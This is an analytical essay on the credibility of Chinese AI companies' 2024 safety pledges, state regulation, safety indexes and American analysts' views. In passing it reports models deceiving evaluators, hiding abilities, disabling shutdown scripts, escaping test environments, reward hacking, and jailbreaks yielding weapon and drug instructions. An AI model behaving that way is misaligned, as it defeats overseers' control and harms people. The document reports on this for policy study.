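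The CAC's side of the government has moved in the same direction. In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its governance framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets that version as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A third version followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from one of the CAC's technical centres.

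TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes well beyond anything in the companies' pledges. Preventing loss of control is one of its five principles, and it calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risk. In its preface, the framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can foresee or manage. It describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities, or disable the script meant to shut them down, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems.

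Political control is still among the concerns. The same list of risks includes training data that disturbs the alignment of a model's values or leads it to produce illegal information. It also includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States. An American official who agreed with a Chinese counterpart that AI *anquan* is important might therefore unknowingly be agreeing that American chip policy is a safety risk. The drafters also still call promoting AI innovation the first priority.

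After three successive frameworks from TC260, it is hard to maintain that Chinese officials use *anquan* only for censorship. A sceptic could still suspect that TC260 wrote the passages on loss of control for foreigners, because the latest framework is bilingual and came out shortly before Xi and Trump met. AI Safety in China mentioned that timing in the headline of its briefing. But the date was probably routine, since TC260 had also published the earlier versions in September, the first of them during the same annual cybersecurity week. A few days before that briefing, the newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

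### Announced and tested

Chinese institutions have written far more about frontier risks than their published tests cover. CAICT's published results narrowed in 2025, when, according to Concordia AI, they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The coding tests did address a frontier risk, the use of models in cyberattacks, and Concordia AI reported that most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against it.

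The first results after the release of Benchmark 2.0 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. CAICT found that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework. Ding's selection of these tests includes some for coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, but none for deception or loss of control. In April 2026, Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

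The low priority given to this risk may explain some of the delay. In a late 2025 report, a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT itself, acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought it unlikely in the near term. That judgement is defensible, and many Western officials would share it, but it gives no reason to think CAICT saw testing DeepSeek for this risk as urgent.

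The regulator's work also has gaps. Carnegie Endowment researchers pointed out that the second framework was not a binding regulatory document, though it might preview future standards. The third has the same form. Three days after its release, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China's national radio broadcaster CNR, quoted Wang Zhiwei, an official at the technical centre that had helped write the framework. Wang said that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well safety guardrails work. Testing guardrails is fairly basic, since they stop a model from giving dangerous help.

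An AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026 could eventually connect the two sides. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads it, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of the vice-chairs. Zhou told the group's first meeting that it should anticipate frontier risks. The priorities that TC260 published days later included agents and safety guardrails, but no standard specifically on deception, loss of control or weapons.

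### Backing for which promise

Whether state backing makes the pledges more credible therefore depends on which meaning of *anquan* is intended. Where it means political content, the state's support makes a company's promise highly credible. The CAC can hold up the filing of a model that fails, and ByteDance's experience with Toutiao shows that officials will punish a company that lets through material they object to. Foreigners can safely assume that Alibaba and Zhipu test their models' answers about Taiwan. However, few foreign governments asked for that promise, and some of their citizens would benefit if the companies didn't keep it.

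The state's support has added much less credibility to pledges where *anquan* means keeping a model from helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control. These pledges are vaguer, few tests have been published, and the standard that supports the filing process omits these risks. Strict enforcement of the political rules doesn't make enforcement of rules on these risks much more likely. Beijing censors chatbots to protect its own authority, and it would need a different reason to delay a popular model over a risk that its own experts consider remote.

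The ambiguity somewhat supports the messaging reading, because a Chinese diplomat can truthfully tell a foreign audience that the country tests its models for safety before release, and let the audience assume what those tests cover. The people who wrote the pledges need not have deceived anyone for this to happen. The diplomat could now also cite Framework 3.0, which covers risks that foreigners would recognise.

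## What the signatories did after signing

The companies have had almost two years to keep their promises, so their conduct should be better evidence than the wording of the pledges. But most accounts of that conduct come from the companies themselves or from CAICT, and they give the least detail about the tests that matter most to foreigners.

### The July 2025 disclosures

In early 2025, CAICT asked the signatories how they were carrying out their promises. According to Concordia AI, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the two American companies describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. CAICT encouraged the Chinese companies to share their own methods of evaluating risk.

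The answers went online in July 2025, on a site that CAICT and AIIA had launched. By CAICT's count, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, including their safety team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia AI described the entries as brief summaries of common practices, "relatively generic" and without much detail on any individual company. The entries showed that Chinese developers red-team their models, but not how Alibaba had tested a particular version of Qwen or what it had found.

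If each of the 18 companies had reported one practice for each of the six promises, there would have been 108 entries. CAICT may have merged similar answers, so the lower number doesn't prove that companies skipped some promises. However, 22 companies had signed by then, so at least four apparently reported nothing.

Outsiders had no way of checking the entries. In January 2026, CAICT proposed sandbox trials and work with third parties as future ways to make sure that companies' disclosures were true and that the measures worked, which suggests that no one had yet verified either.

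### Whether DeepSeek dropped out

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. If they were right, the most famous signatory had dropped out within seven months, and Beijing had either failed to prevent it or not tried. Others reply that there was nothing yet for DeepSeek to sign, and that it had just reported on how it was keeping its original promises.

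The reply is right about the signing. The 2025 Framework that CAICT published lists no companies, so it is no more evidence that DeepSeek was absent than that Alibaba or Tencent was. DeepSeek may have stayed away from the launch event, but that would matter much less than refusing to renew its promises.

CAICT's account of the July 2025 reporting gives the number of companies but not their names, so it is harder to establish whether DeepSeek reported. Even if all five of the newer signatories were among the 18 companies that did, at least 13 of the original 17 must have reported too. DeepSeek therefore probably reported, but it could be one of the four or fewer that did not. Even if it did, foreigners would learn very little about how it tests its models from its share of 43 generic entries.

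### The promises one by one

There is reasonable evidence that the larger signatories have safety teams, as they promised. CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and that China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure and services. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, gave Alibaba's cloud business credit for having a safety team for its Qwen models and a company-wide security team.

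CAICT is unsure how much the companies' AI safety teams can do. It says that safety staff in a large company usually belong to one business department, while managing an AI system also involves the IT, research and legal departments, and a small department struggles to get the rest of the company to act.

In its advice on risk baselines, CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of setting limits for legal compliance. Alibaba has defined requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT cites OpenAI, and its examples of testing models for deception come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Western research groups. CAICT had the 43 disclosures by then, and it thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help with the report. It would presumably have used a Chinese example of a frontier baseline if a good one had been available.

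The record on testing before release is mixed. DeepSeek's own technical papers report that users could bypass its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, a result the China Media Project highlighted in late 2025. So DeepSeek does run such tests and sometimes publishes unfavourable results. It claimed that a separate risk control system had dealt with the problem.

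The China Media Project was not convinced. It tested DeepSeek-R1 on the company's website, where that system was presumably running, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both models gave instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI had long since closed the same loophole, and it terminated the testers' accounts after a single attempt. These were informal tests of two models, and other developers' safeguards fail too. But if DeepSeek and Alibaba had red-teamed the models as promised, they either missed a basic weakness or knew about it and released the models anyway. The 2024 Commitments don't clearly rule out releasing a model with a known weakness, because they require testing but set no pass mark.

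Companies appear to be doing more on data and infrastructure. According to CAICT, a Tencent tool checks 30 types of AI component for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek runs code audits and penetration tests on its training platform and other systems. Ant Group worked with university researchers on a way to find contaminated entries in the vocabulary a model uses to build its text. A careful company would do these things anyway, so they are weak evidence that the state's involvement changed anything.

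The signatories have also published safety research. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy described a method in which two strong models debate each other to help a weaker model supervise them. The method addresses a frontier problem, how people could oversee systems more capable than themselves. But the paper came out within weeks of the pledge, so the work must have started before the pledge. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing its task properly.

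Huawei's best-known contribution is a version of DeepSeek's model that it modified with Zhejiang University. According to TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules*, the model blocked nearly all of 14 common threats and more than 40% of attempts to get round its safeguards, while scoring within 1% of the original on several ability tests. Better safeguards evidently don't have to make a model much less useful. But Huawei built the model to comply with Chinese regulation, and more than half of the attempts to get round its safeguards may still have succeeded.

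### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available comparison of Chinese and Western companies, although it does not measure compliance with the 2024 Commitments. It covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from published documents and a company survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, using their own weightings, and the institute averaged their grades. Grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

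| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
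| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies in the table signed the 2024 Commitments but scored well below the leading American developers. Zhipu and Alibaba still finished ahead of xAI, an American company, and all three Chinese companies finished ahead of Mistral, a French one. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem, which seems fair because the three failing companies come from three continents.

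The Chinese companies' grades have not improved since the previous edition, in winter 2025. Zhipu fell from D to D-, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could explain some of the decline. OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell.

The institute criticised all three Chinese companies for almost the same reasons. None had published a safety framework or a clear whistleblowing policy, and their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". But Zhipu was more open than its Chinese peers and had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than others about its models' tendency to misbehave, and did better than expected on safety benchmarks. The institute listed progress for both companies but none for DeepSeek.

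The existential safety grades are open to the criticism that an American institute worried about human extinction marked Chinese companies down for not sharing its concerns. Those companies never promised to prepare for that risk in the way the institute wants. But six of the nine companies failed that part, including Meta, and the panel included Zeng Yi, a prominent Beijing researcher whom CnAISDA's website lists as one of its leaders.

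A more serious limitation is that the index rewards companies for publishing. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. If Alibaba does excellent red-teaming in secret, its grade will hardly reflect that. The index's indicators also include several voluntary commitments, such as those made in Seoul, but not the Chinese pledge, so a company could keep all six of its promises to AIIA and still do badly. The emphasis on publishing matters less to a foreign government, which cannot rely on safety work it never hears about.

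### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also promised risk frameworks when they signed the Seoul Commitments, and outsiders can easily check whether these have been published. By October 2025 none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, according to the article in AI Frontiers, which also called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

Zhipu still had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in the summer of 2026, two years after signing the pledge in Seoul. The institute did not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so it is unclear whether either has published one since. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, but Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, has not.

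In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework meant for any developer of general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers. The two organisations also tested 18 models against it. Zhipu could have adapted that document in a few weeks, so lack of expertise is not a convincing excuse. The state-backed Laboratory did not sign the 2024 Commitments, yet it came closer to what Seoul required than the Chinese companies that had promised to do it.

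There is no sign that the Chinese government tried to get Zhipu to publish the document it had already promised, though this would have been one of the easiest ways to start persuading foreigners to believe Chinese companies' pledges. Zhipu's failure is therefore not clear evidence for having the companies' own state organise pledges, even though the British and South Korean governments had little power over Zhipu.

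A framework does not necessarily bind the company that adopts it. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. But foreigners know about these changes because the companies had published the original pledges.

### Conduct in 2026

Zhipu provided the clearest example of restraint by a signatory. On 14 August 2026 it announced that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run the model. It wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu shared the model with vetted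 security partners during that period and published its scores on two hacking benchmarks.

This fits the promises to test models before release and to take precautions with open-source projects. It was also a sacrifice for Zhipu, because two weeks is a long time in a market where competitors release models constantly. It is the closest thing to a costly signal in the published evidence about the signatories.

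Zhipu still gave up little by delaying the release, and the delay gave only temporary protection. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date. Once Zhipu released its weights, it could no longer stop people from removing the safeguards. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also excellent publicity. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments as well as the Chinese ones, so even if a promise influenced the delay, it may not have been the one CAICT wrote.

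ByteDance's new safety department is weaker evidence than its name suggests. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit that ranks alongside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the unit grew out of a data team, and most of its reported work is finding, creating and cleaning training data. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* likewise describes its core function as providing data services for ByteDance's models, and reports that the company was still deciding the unit's structure and staffing.

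Clean training data helps make models safe, and a senior executive responsible for "safety" is better than none. In October, Concordia AI also reported a new safety department at ByteDance, which may be the same unit or a later one. Until ByteDance explains what the department can do, such as whether it can delay a release, foreigners should probably regard it as a data team with some safety duties.

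Moonshot, the main Chinese developer that did not sign, has also become more cautious. According to Concordia AI, it had limited the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking by late October 2026. So within a few months a signatory and a non-signatory had both responded to the same danger, most likely because their models had become good enough at hacking to worry the companies, their customers or the authorities.

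Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen several times over, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Independent testing like this is more informative than a company's description of its own red-teaming, but a trend across the field cannot show whether a pledge made in December 2024 affected it.

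The split Concordia AI found in May matches what visitors to Shanghai heard that summer. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) recorded their impressions of the World AI Conference for the Asia Society in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Graylin concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow government rules and already find them burdensome. Loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions are paying more attention to it.

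Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a laboratory with too few chips will test less thoroughly. That may be partly true, but Chinese companies badly want the restrictions lifted, which gives them an interest in making that argument.

If the laboratories do treat safety as compliance, a lot depends on whether they see the 2024 Commitments as rules. A cautious manager might follow a pledge from a ministry's think tank because it feels close enough to an instruction. But a manager who thinks in terms of compliance will also ask what happens to companies that ignore the pledge, and so far they appear to face no consequences.

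Triolo was more hopeful about the wider system. He saw a growing network of specialised safety institutions and a major change in thinking since the previous year's conference. He considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of these institutions at testing frontier models. But he found little public evidence that it can legally require Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu to give it access to their models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The Laboratory also develops its own models, so those companies might be reluctant to show it theirs.

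### Separating the state's part from everything else

Isolating the effect of state organisation would require data on two groups of similar companies that made the same promises at the same time, one at the government's request and the other on its own initiative. The data would also need to show how both groups behaved beforehand. Nobody has such data, and the available substitutes all have serious problems.

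The simplest substitute is to compare Chinese companies that signed with those that did not. Moonshot's limits on hacking suggest that the difference is small, and so does published research. In March 2025 Concordia AI noted a paper on overseeing superhuman AI from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company that had not signed the 2024 Commitments. Alibaba's researchers had published the same kind of work two months earlier.

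This comparison does not isolate the pledge's effect, though. Companies chose whether to sign, and those that already had safety teams had less to lose by promising to have one, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was. But the CAC's rules apply to Moonshot as much as to Alibaba, and non-signatories can copy signatories, which would hide any effect the pledge had. Most of the leading developers signed, so there are few others to compare them with. The Future of Life Institute didn't grade Moonshot or any other Chinese company outside the pledge.

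Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing weights. By the end of October, China had introduced new AI export controls. Zhipu and Moonshot may have acted partly to show the authorities that harsher rules were unnecessary. If so, the state influenced them through the threat of regulation.

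Chinese signatories can also be compared with the American companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

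These results give reason to doubt that American companies keep their voluntary promises, but nobody has scored the Chinese companies in the same way. The promises also differ. Protecting weights from theft makes little sense for a model that the developer gives away, as DeepSeek and Zhipu usually do. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had disclosed, so applying their method to 43 generic summaries would probably give the Chinese companies low marks whether or not they had done the work.

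The bigger problem is that the White House organised its commitments too. Comparing the two sets of companies might show which government is better at getting companies to keep their word, but it can't show what difference government involvement makes. The 16 companies that made commitments to the White House scored 52% on average, but one scored 83%. A company's own priorities evidently matter a great deal even when a state has organised the pledge.

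Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments, in a form that others can verify. CAICT's site partly meets the call for disclosure. If CAICT published each company's answers under its name, with dates and test results, researchers could at least track each company over time.

The institute's index allows a rough comparison of how the Chinese companies perform where China has binding rules and where safety work is mostly voluntary. On current harms, an area that includes watermarking, privacy and performance on safety benchmarks, Zhipu and Alibaba both got C-, better than Meta, xAI or Mistral. China has binding rules on several of these subjects. On risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and is mostly voluntary in China, all three Chinese companies failed.

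The two areas differ in other ways. The risk assessment grades also depend on outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws, which AIIA never asked companies to promise, and the companies may run tests that they don't publish. But the gap is what one would expect if Chinese developers followed the law and the pledge added little. State ownership doesn't seem to have changed this so far. DeepSeek, which Graylin reports is now partly state-owned, has the lowest grade of the three.

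## Which reading American analysts have adopted

Few American analysts have used the signatories' record to argue for or against trusting the pledges, though it could support either argument. Most of the recent texts on AI safety in China from American institutions don't mention the pledges. Singer has written the most about them. During 2025 he went from treating the ministry's involvement as a reason for confidence to asking whether the companies were keeping their pledges.

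### How Singer's position changed

Singer first wrote about the pledges in January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit, where he hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments. The American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little by then. He saw company promises as "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent, and he thought MIIT's backing gave the Chinese promises extra weight. He may have judged them more generously because he was arguing for more signatures.

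By June, Singer and colleagues were using the pledges to make a different argument in their paper on CnAISDA. They counted the pledges as a clear victory for the Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, because an idea from a foreign summit had spread to China without a treaty. State organisation supports that argument, since it shows that the idea had become politically acceptable in Beijing. It is much weaker evidence of compliance, and Singer and colleagues left open whether CAICT and AIIA could use the pledges to bring China closer to international standards. They leaned towards the messaging reading of the government's motives, although that passage was about CnAISDA rather than the pledges.

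In October the same three authors wrote in AI Frontiers that compliance was "a key indicator" of how seriously China takes safety, and that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. They still thought the Chinese pledges closely resembled the Seoul ones, as Singer had in January, but they no longer argued that the ministry's backing gave the promises more weight. They also said that work by CnAISDA inside China, such as testing models, would impress them more than its diplomacy.

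In January, Singer treated the state's role as itself a reason to take the companies' promises seriously. By October, he expected the companies themselves to provide the evidence. He never withdrew his January argument and didn't need to, because a pledge can matter to Chinese regulators and still be broken. He also had two co-authors by October, and there was more to check because the companies had had several more months to carry out their promises.

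In 2026 his articles no longer mentioned the pledges. In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) argued that the two countries should compare how they test models and build safeguards. As evidence of Chinese progress, they cited the government's safety framework of September 2025 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 models. They thought talk about AI risks was still more common in China than concrete policy.

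A month later, on the eve of the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He had to explain why talks might go better than they had in Geneva in May 2024, when American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who mainly wanted export controls lifted. As an example of what had changed, he cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and noted that Jack Clark of Anthropic had found the results similar to his own company's. He did not use the pledges, though they would have been an obvious example, since the companies signed them seven months after Geneva.

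This omission is more informative than most because Singer knew the pledges well and had a natural place to mention them. It is still limited evidence, since the article was short. He may have lost confidence in the pledges, or he may have thought test results would persuade American readers more easily.

### Judging Chinese models by tests

Other analysts have also preferred test results to pledges. Knight and Singer cite American government research which found that R1-0528, a DeepSeek model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When testers used standard methods of getting round its safeguards, it gave harmful answers 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models.

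DeepSeek released that model in May 2025, five months after it promised to red-team its models before release. Knight and Singer could have used the results to argue that the promise had achieved little, but they don't connect the two. The pledge sets no pass mark, so the results don't prove that DeepSeek broke it. A foreign government can still learn from them what it most needs to know about the model, whether or not DeepSeek kept its promise.

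The same essay gives an example of how Knight and Singer think Chinese practice improves. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Chinese authorities first celebrated and then punished him, and after an international outcry Beijing outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer say only that the rules now match Western ones "at least on paper". In their account, binding law followed a scandal and foreign pressure, without any voluntary pledge by the laboratories.

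In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) at the Brookings Institution propose that officials and technical experts exchange testing protocols and red-teaming methods. They oppose bargaining over commitments and would rather each country take the precautions it considers sensible, then perhaps announce them alongside the other. A domestic pledge that Chinese companies made for Chinese reasons would fit that approach quite well, but MacCarthy and Schonander don't mention the existing one.

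In the Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin accepts the sceptics' point that many of China's offers require little of Beijing. He still thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present and creates "a new verification surface", meaning something new that the other side can check. His examples include a shared vocabulary for reporting incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise.

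Graylin's argument seriously challenges the idea that foreigners should only trust signals that require a sacrifice from the sender. A promise that requires no sacrifice can still be useful if it lets outsiders see something they couldn't see before. The 2024 Commitments do poorly on this test, though. The companies' disclosures were the part that could have given foreigners something to check, but CAICT's account of them was too general.

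Triolo is mainly concerned with evaluators' independence and their legal access to models. He reports a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Neither Triolo nor Graylin mentions the company pledges when discussing safety, although Triolo lists CAICT among the bodies in China's growing safety network.

Testing appeals to Americans because their government can examine any publicly downloadable model without having to trust its developer. Testing works less well for safety teams, emergency procedures and models that a company uses only internally, and it would stop working if Beijing kept the most capable models within China, as press reports in July 2026 suggested it might. A believable pledge would then matter more to Washington than it does now.

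### Understanding instead of trust

Few Americans know AIIA's history as well as Matt Sheehan, who reconstructed the work of its 2019 committee. His main proposal for dealing with China, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and tells the other something about how it does so. The proposal does not involve AIIA's pledges.

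Sheehan writes that this process does not depend on believing that the other side will honour "good faith pledges". He is discussing governments, so the phrase is not a verdict on Alibaba or DeepSeek, but his reasoning applies to companies too. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously and are testing for it, the Americans can't simply accept that. But over a long conversation, they can often tell whether the officials have thought hard about the problem and put effort into safeguards. Combined with an analysis of China's interests, that knowledge helps to predict what the Chinese side will do.

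Technical understanding is useful evidence because it is hard to fake. An official can easily read out a promise to test for deception, but one who has never dealt with the problem will struggle to answer a specialist's follow-up questions. Sheehan admits that understanding guarantees nothing, because people who understand a risk may still decide to ignore it. The 2024 Commitments offer little evidence of such understanding, because their drafters could borrow much of the language from Seoul.

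Sheehan draws his lessons for Americans from the compulsory parts of China's system: registration and testing of models, technical standards, labels for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. He also warns against treating safety as a favour China does the United States in return for chips, because a "half-hearted concession" would not work. This warning matters for the messaging reading because Sheehan would expect safety practices to be poor if companies adopted them mainly to please foreigners.

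Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, pointed out in his ChinAI newsletter that CAICT anonymises most of its test results, but that is not a view on whether state organisation makes the companies' pledges more credible.

DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published five short responses to the July 2026 conference in its *Forum*. They discuss Xi's speech and the initiatives around it, and none mentions the pledges. Samm Sacks of New America comes closest to the backing reading. She describes officials using careful language on stage, which companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and tighter rules on what companies can publish.

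Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, is closer to the messaging reading. She argues that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreigners' concerns, particularly in markets where they want Chinese models to succeed. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action will follow. Rebecca Arcesati, who works at a German institute rather than an American one, would watch whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or just to tighter control of the industry.

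### The state as the source of the danger

The harshest assessment comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that annotated the White House commitments in 2023. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) assesses seven Chinese developers' models by what they can already do rather than by how far they trail American ones. All seven developers except Moonshot signed the 2024 Commitments.

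Remler agrees with the backing reading that Chinese companies cannot refuse the Party. He cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to help the intelligence services, and concludes that any company can act as an instrument of state power. Singer thought in January 2025 that close ties to the state made companies' promises more serious, whereas Remler thinks such ties make the companies more dangerous. Both assume that Beijing has ample power over the companies, and they disagree mainly about what it would use that power for.

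He also holds a strong version of the view that "safety" means something else in China. He writes that Chinese AI governance "is an instrument of political control", and that Beijing leaves terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what they mean at home. His account covers laws, CAC rules, technical standards and TC260's second framework, but not the company pledges. An analyst who accepted his account could easily extend it to the pledges, and would then expect state organisation to make them less credible.

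The claim is too sweeping, though. Remler cites challenges to the social order and the safety of supply chains, two items from TC260's list of risks, as evidence. Both are in the framework, but so are the warnings Knight and Singer found about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and about AI that copies itself beyond human control. Remler is right that political control is a large part of Chinese AI governance, but the framework doesn't support his suggestion that there is little else in it. The framework's third version, published three months after his report, makes that suggestion even harder to defend.

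Most of the other analysts take a milder position. Knight and Singer write that Beijing historically prioritised political content but is widening its focus. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" means security and control of information, while Triolo thinks this is starting to change. American analysts broadly agree that the Chinese term has a strong political element, but disagree about how fast its meaning is broadening. None of them applies the point to the pledges as Colville did. His employer, the China Media Project, began at the University of Hong Kong and is hard to class as an American institution.

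Remler asks nothing of Chinese companies in his six recommendations. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. He also wants the Energy Department to run a classified programme of adversarial testing. So although Remler disagrees sharply with Knight and Singer about cooperating with China, all three rely on the same kind of evidence and cite the finding about malicious instructions.

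### Two early notices of AIIA

Two days after Singer's first article, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggested that the two countries discuss an AIIA document, but the document was AIIA's AI Risk Management System, not the pledges. RAND was concerned that technical cooperation on safety could also make Chinese models more capable, so it recommended safer subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

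RAND argued for early contact by citing the example of locks for nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which was possible because experts had already been in contact. Contact with AIIA can be useful in the same way even if nobody believes its members' promises, because an American official would only need to learn how AIIA thinks about risk.

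The pledges appear in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents run by a project at Georgetown University. Its editors marked the China AI Industry Alliance's text as especially important or interesting. The entry's summary describes the contents neutrally and does not discuss whether the companies will comply. The entry lists the pledge as "enacted", which is odd for a voluntary promise and could mislead someone searching the database for laws.

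### American officials and the 2026 talks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest public explanation of what Washington wanted after the May 2026 summit. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

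The signatories' promise to take precautions with open-source projects is somewhat relevant to Bessent's aim, because open models are the easiest for criminals or terrorists to obtain, but there is no sign that he had the promise in mind. MacCarthy and Schonander would not want the talks to press China over open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

An earlier paper, Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), also does not discuss the pledges. They wrote it for Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. Their chapter on Chinese policy discusses four official documents issued between 2019 and July 2024. They cite Singer's January article, the main American account of the pledges, but only in a footnote to a sentence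 about competition between DeepSeek and American companies.

The Chinese promise that Americans do cite is Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman call it a significant breakthrough. MacCarthy and Schonander treat it as a possible model for future understandings. Sullivan opens *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) with it, calling it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. He was Biden's national security adviser, so he had a personal interest in the agreement's success.

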